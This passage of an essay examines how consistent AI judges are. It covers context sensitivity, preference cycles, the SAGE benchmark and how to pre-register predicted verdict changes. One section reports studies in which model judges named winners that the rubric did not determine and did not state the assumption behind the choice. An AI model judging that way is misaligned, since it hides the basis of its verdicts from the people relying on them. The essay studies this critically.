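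*Strategy Trendslop as Parasitic Spontaneous Order* reports a pilot study with a different result. In 240 runs on four of the dilemmas, both GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded strongly to context. The pilot is too small to overturn the larger study, but both could be right if the pilot's descriptions pointed more clearly to one answer than the larger study's did.

A test using companies for which strategists agree on the answer could settle the matter. For example, a company that sells road salt to town councils that must accept the lowest bid should compete on cost, while a maker of custom wedding cakes should probably differentiate. A model that recommends differentiation to both has ignored a relevant difference. The model also fails if it changes its advice to the salt company when only the company's name has changed.

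### Cycles in a judge's preferences

Another consistency test, which needs no edited cases, checks whether a judge's preferences are transitive. If the judge prefers page A to page B, and B to page C, it should also prefer A to C. If it prefers C to A instead, its preferences form a cycle. Statisticians have long counted such cycles to check judges, a practice that *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) traces to Kendall and Smith.

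A cycle can arise even if the judge makes no mistake in any single comparison. Suppose a bakery has three candidate pages, and the judge ranks them on three criteria:

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legibility | A | B | C |
| Warmth | B | C | A |
| Originality | C | A | B |

Page A beats page B on legibility and originality, B beats page C on legibility and warmth, and C beats A on warmth and originality. If the better page is the one that wins on most of the three criteria, each verdict is correct and the three verdicts form a cycle. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) gives the same example with three raters instead of three criteria. The pattern is usually named after Condorcet, who described it in voting in the eighteenth century.

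The problem is the rule for combining the criteria. If each page gets 3 points for best, 2 for middle and 1 for worst on each criterion, and warmth counts for 50%, legibility for 30% and originality for 20%, then B scores 2.3, C scores 1.9 and A scores 1.8, which removes the cycle. But someone has to choose those weights, and a rubric that only lists the criteria doesn't specify them.

AI judges often pick a winner when the criteria don't determine one, without disclosing that they have done so. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) told six open models which of two answers did better on each of five criteria. The models were to name a winner only if it was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. In 1,345 conflicting cases, where each answer was better at something, the models still named a winner 9% to 81% of the time. In the 577 instances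 where a model chose the same winner with the answers shown in either order, it always chose the one that led on more criteria. The instructions had ruled out this kind of majority voting, which is also the rule that produces the bakery's cycle.

Models that reasoned before answering almost never broke the rule, but reasoning can't supply a trade-off that the rubric leaves out. When the newer GPT-6.1 Sol compared full answers under a rubric that gave no trade-offs, it picked a winner without stating its assumption in 29.8% of 400 conflicts.

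### Does a cycle have to be a mistake?

The money pump is a standard argument in philosophy and economics that cyclic preferences are irrational. Suppose the bakery owns page A and will pay €100 to swap its current page for any page it prefers. It pays to replace A with C, then C with B, then B with A. It now has the page it started with and is €300 poorer.

The bakery can avoid this by looking at all three pages before paying for anything. The argument therefore shows that acting on such comparisons one at a time is a bad policy, not that any of the three was wrong. An AI agent that revises a page and keeps every version the judge prefers to the last one could keep cycling through the same versions, with the judge approving each step. For that use, even a cycle with a good explanation is a serious problem.

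Cycle counts also need a baseline. A judge that tosses a coin for each of the three comparisons produces a cycle only 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible results are cycles. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts were non-transitive in 4% to 8% of cases and GPT-3.5-Turbo's in 21% to 23%. GPT-3.5-Turbo therefore did little better than a coin. A judge can also avoid cycles entirely by always preferring the longer text.

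Repeating the comparisons can help separate random error from competing standards. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had seven open models repeatedly compare jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. In nearly every case, the models' choices were more inconsistent than a single ranking with random errors could explain. A mixture of several internally consistent rankings often predicted the choices better.

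For jokes, some of those rankings may be different but reasonable points of view. But OLMo 3 7B's choices about city populations also looked like a mixture of nearly five rankings, and only one ranking of cities by population is correct. So a pattern in a judge's inconsistency is not evidence that the inconsistency is justified.

Splitting a judgement into separate criteria doesn't remove cycles either. In *Back to Blackwell* (2026), a judge that assessed each checklist item separately still produced cycles, though fewer than one that gave a single overall preference.

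### The SAGE benchmark

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, built SAGE, a benchmark that tests judges only by their consistency. It has 650 questions with six answers each, and the judge compares every pair of answers in both orders, which makes 30 verdicts per question. In the hard version, one model wrote all six answers, so they are close in quality.

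SAGE reports two measures. One is how often the verdict flips between the two orders. The other, meant to capture transitivity, is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that would have to change to give a consistent ranking, with ties allowed.

The two measures overlap heavily because every pair with an order flip needs at least one change. With 15 pairs, the transitivity measure is therefore at least 15 times the flip rate. The last column of the table shows that minimum for the hard version.

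| Judge | Pairs that flipped with order | Changes needed | Changes that order flips alone require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.0% | 4.08 | 3.75 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 43.6% | 6.70 | 6.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 8.87 | 8.60 |
| People | 33.2% | 6.52 | 4.98 |

Nearly all of the models' apparent transitivity failures are order flips counted a second time. According to the study's summary, both Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of difficult cases, but the detailed figure for GPT-5-Chat is 43.6%.

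Feng and colleagues read the human figures as evidence that people's judgements are unstable too, but they gave the two orders of each pair to different people. The 33.2% is therefore a rate of disagreement between people, none of whom need have contradicted themselves. People also needed about 1.5 changes beyond the minimum, more than any of the models, as one would expect from pooling the verdicts of people who rank the answers differently.

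Judges that did well on SAGE also made fewer errors on two benchmarks with known answers, with correlations of 0.79 to 0.89 across 13 models. This makes SAGE a reasonable way to screen out bad judges, but a perfect score doesn't prove that a judge is good, because a judge that always prefers the longer answer would get one too.

Feng and colleagues suspected that judges apply different criteria to different pairs of answers to the same question. When they had each judge write one rubric per question and use it for every pair, order flips fell by 16.1%. At least some of the inconsistency was therefore unwarranted, because the judges had no good reason to change their criteria when the question hadn't changed. A fixed rubric can still be wrong if the question doesn't say who the answer is for.

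### Hard comparisons and small improvements

SAGE's requirement of a consistent ranking may be too strict for close calls. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) that two options can be comparable even though neither is better and they are not equal. She calls such options "on a par".

Her argument uses small improvements. A careful designer might think neither of the undertaker's two sober logos is better than the other. If they were exactly equal, any improvement to the serif logo, such as slightly better spacing, would make it the better of the two. But the designer may think the new version is better than the old one and still not better than the logo without serifs, which would mean the original two were not exactly equal.

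If the designer can express this only by declaring ties, SAGE counts an error. The designer ties the plain logo with both the old serif logo and the new one, so the two serif logos should also tie, but the designer prefers the new one. SAGE would require two changes to repair this, although on Chang's view there is nothing to repair.

Other philosophers reply that the designer is unsure which logo is better, or that "better" is too vague to settle the matter. An evaluator can avoid taking sides by letting judges answer "neither is better" and not treating that answer as a claim that the two are exactly equal. Once the client has fixed the trade-offs, a judge's strict preferences should still not form a cycle. The evaluator should also include some pairs with a clear winner, because otherwise a judge could avoid failing any test by always answering "neither".

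### Predicting the changes before the test

Letting a judge's answers change with the context can protect a bad judge as well as a good one. Any two business plans differ in hundreds of ways, so a judge that has contradicted itself can always point to a difference and say that it mattered. That isn't enough under Dancy's view, because if a feature counts differently in two cases, something else about the cases must explain why.

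The remedy, as in a bias test, is to write down which changes should affect the answer, and in which direction, before the judge sees the cases. The cargo-bike company could do this when choosing between a distributor, who takes 30% of sales, and its own sales team, which would cost €600,000 a year. If the board asks only which is cheaper, the company can work out most of the predictions with arithmetic.

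| Change to the plan | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Expected sales rise from €1.5 million to €3 million | The judge switches to the sales team |
| Expected sales rise from €1.2 million to €1.5 million | The judge stays with the distributor |
| With sales of €3 million, the distributor's fee falls from 30% to 15% | The judge switches to the distributor |
| The two options swap places in the question | No change |
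| A rival opens a shop in Porto | None, because the directors disagree |

Whether a change in a detail is relevant can depend on its size. A higher sales forecast should change the verdict only if it passes €2 million, the point at which the two options cost the same. If the test contained only increases large enough to pass that point, a judge that switches whenever the forecast rises would appear to respond correctly.

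When the predictions include a direction, the score should count only moves in that direction, after both relevant and irrelevant edits. A judge that tosses a coin changes its verdict in half of all cases but moves from the distributor to the sales team in only a quarter. If the evaluator counts only moves in the predicted direction after relevant edits but every move after irrelevant ones, the coin scores 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25 instead of zero.

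The evaluator should not score cases on which the directors disagree, such as the rival's shop in Porto, but should report how many there were, because a test that leaves out most of the cases a board cares about gives little evidence of the judge's value to that board.

Written predictions can be wrong too. The directors may share a fashionable but mistaken belief, or the judge may have noticed something they missed, for example that a distributor who sells too little can drop the company at short notice. If the judge's reason persuades them, they can change the prediction for the next test, which should use new cases, but they shouldn't change the score of the test they just ran.
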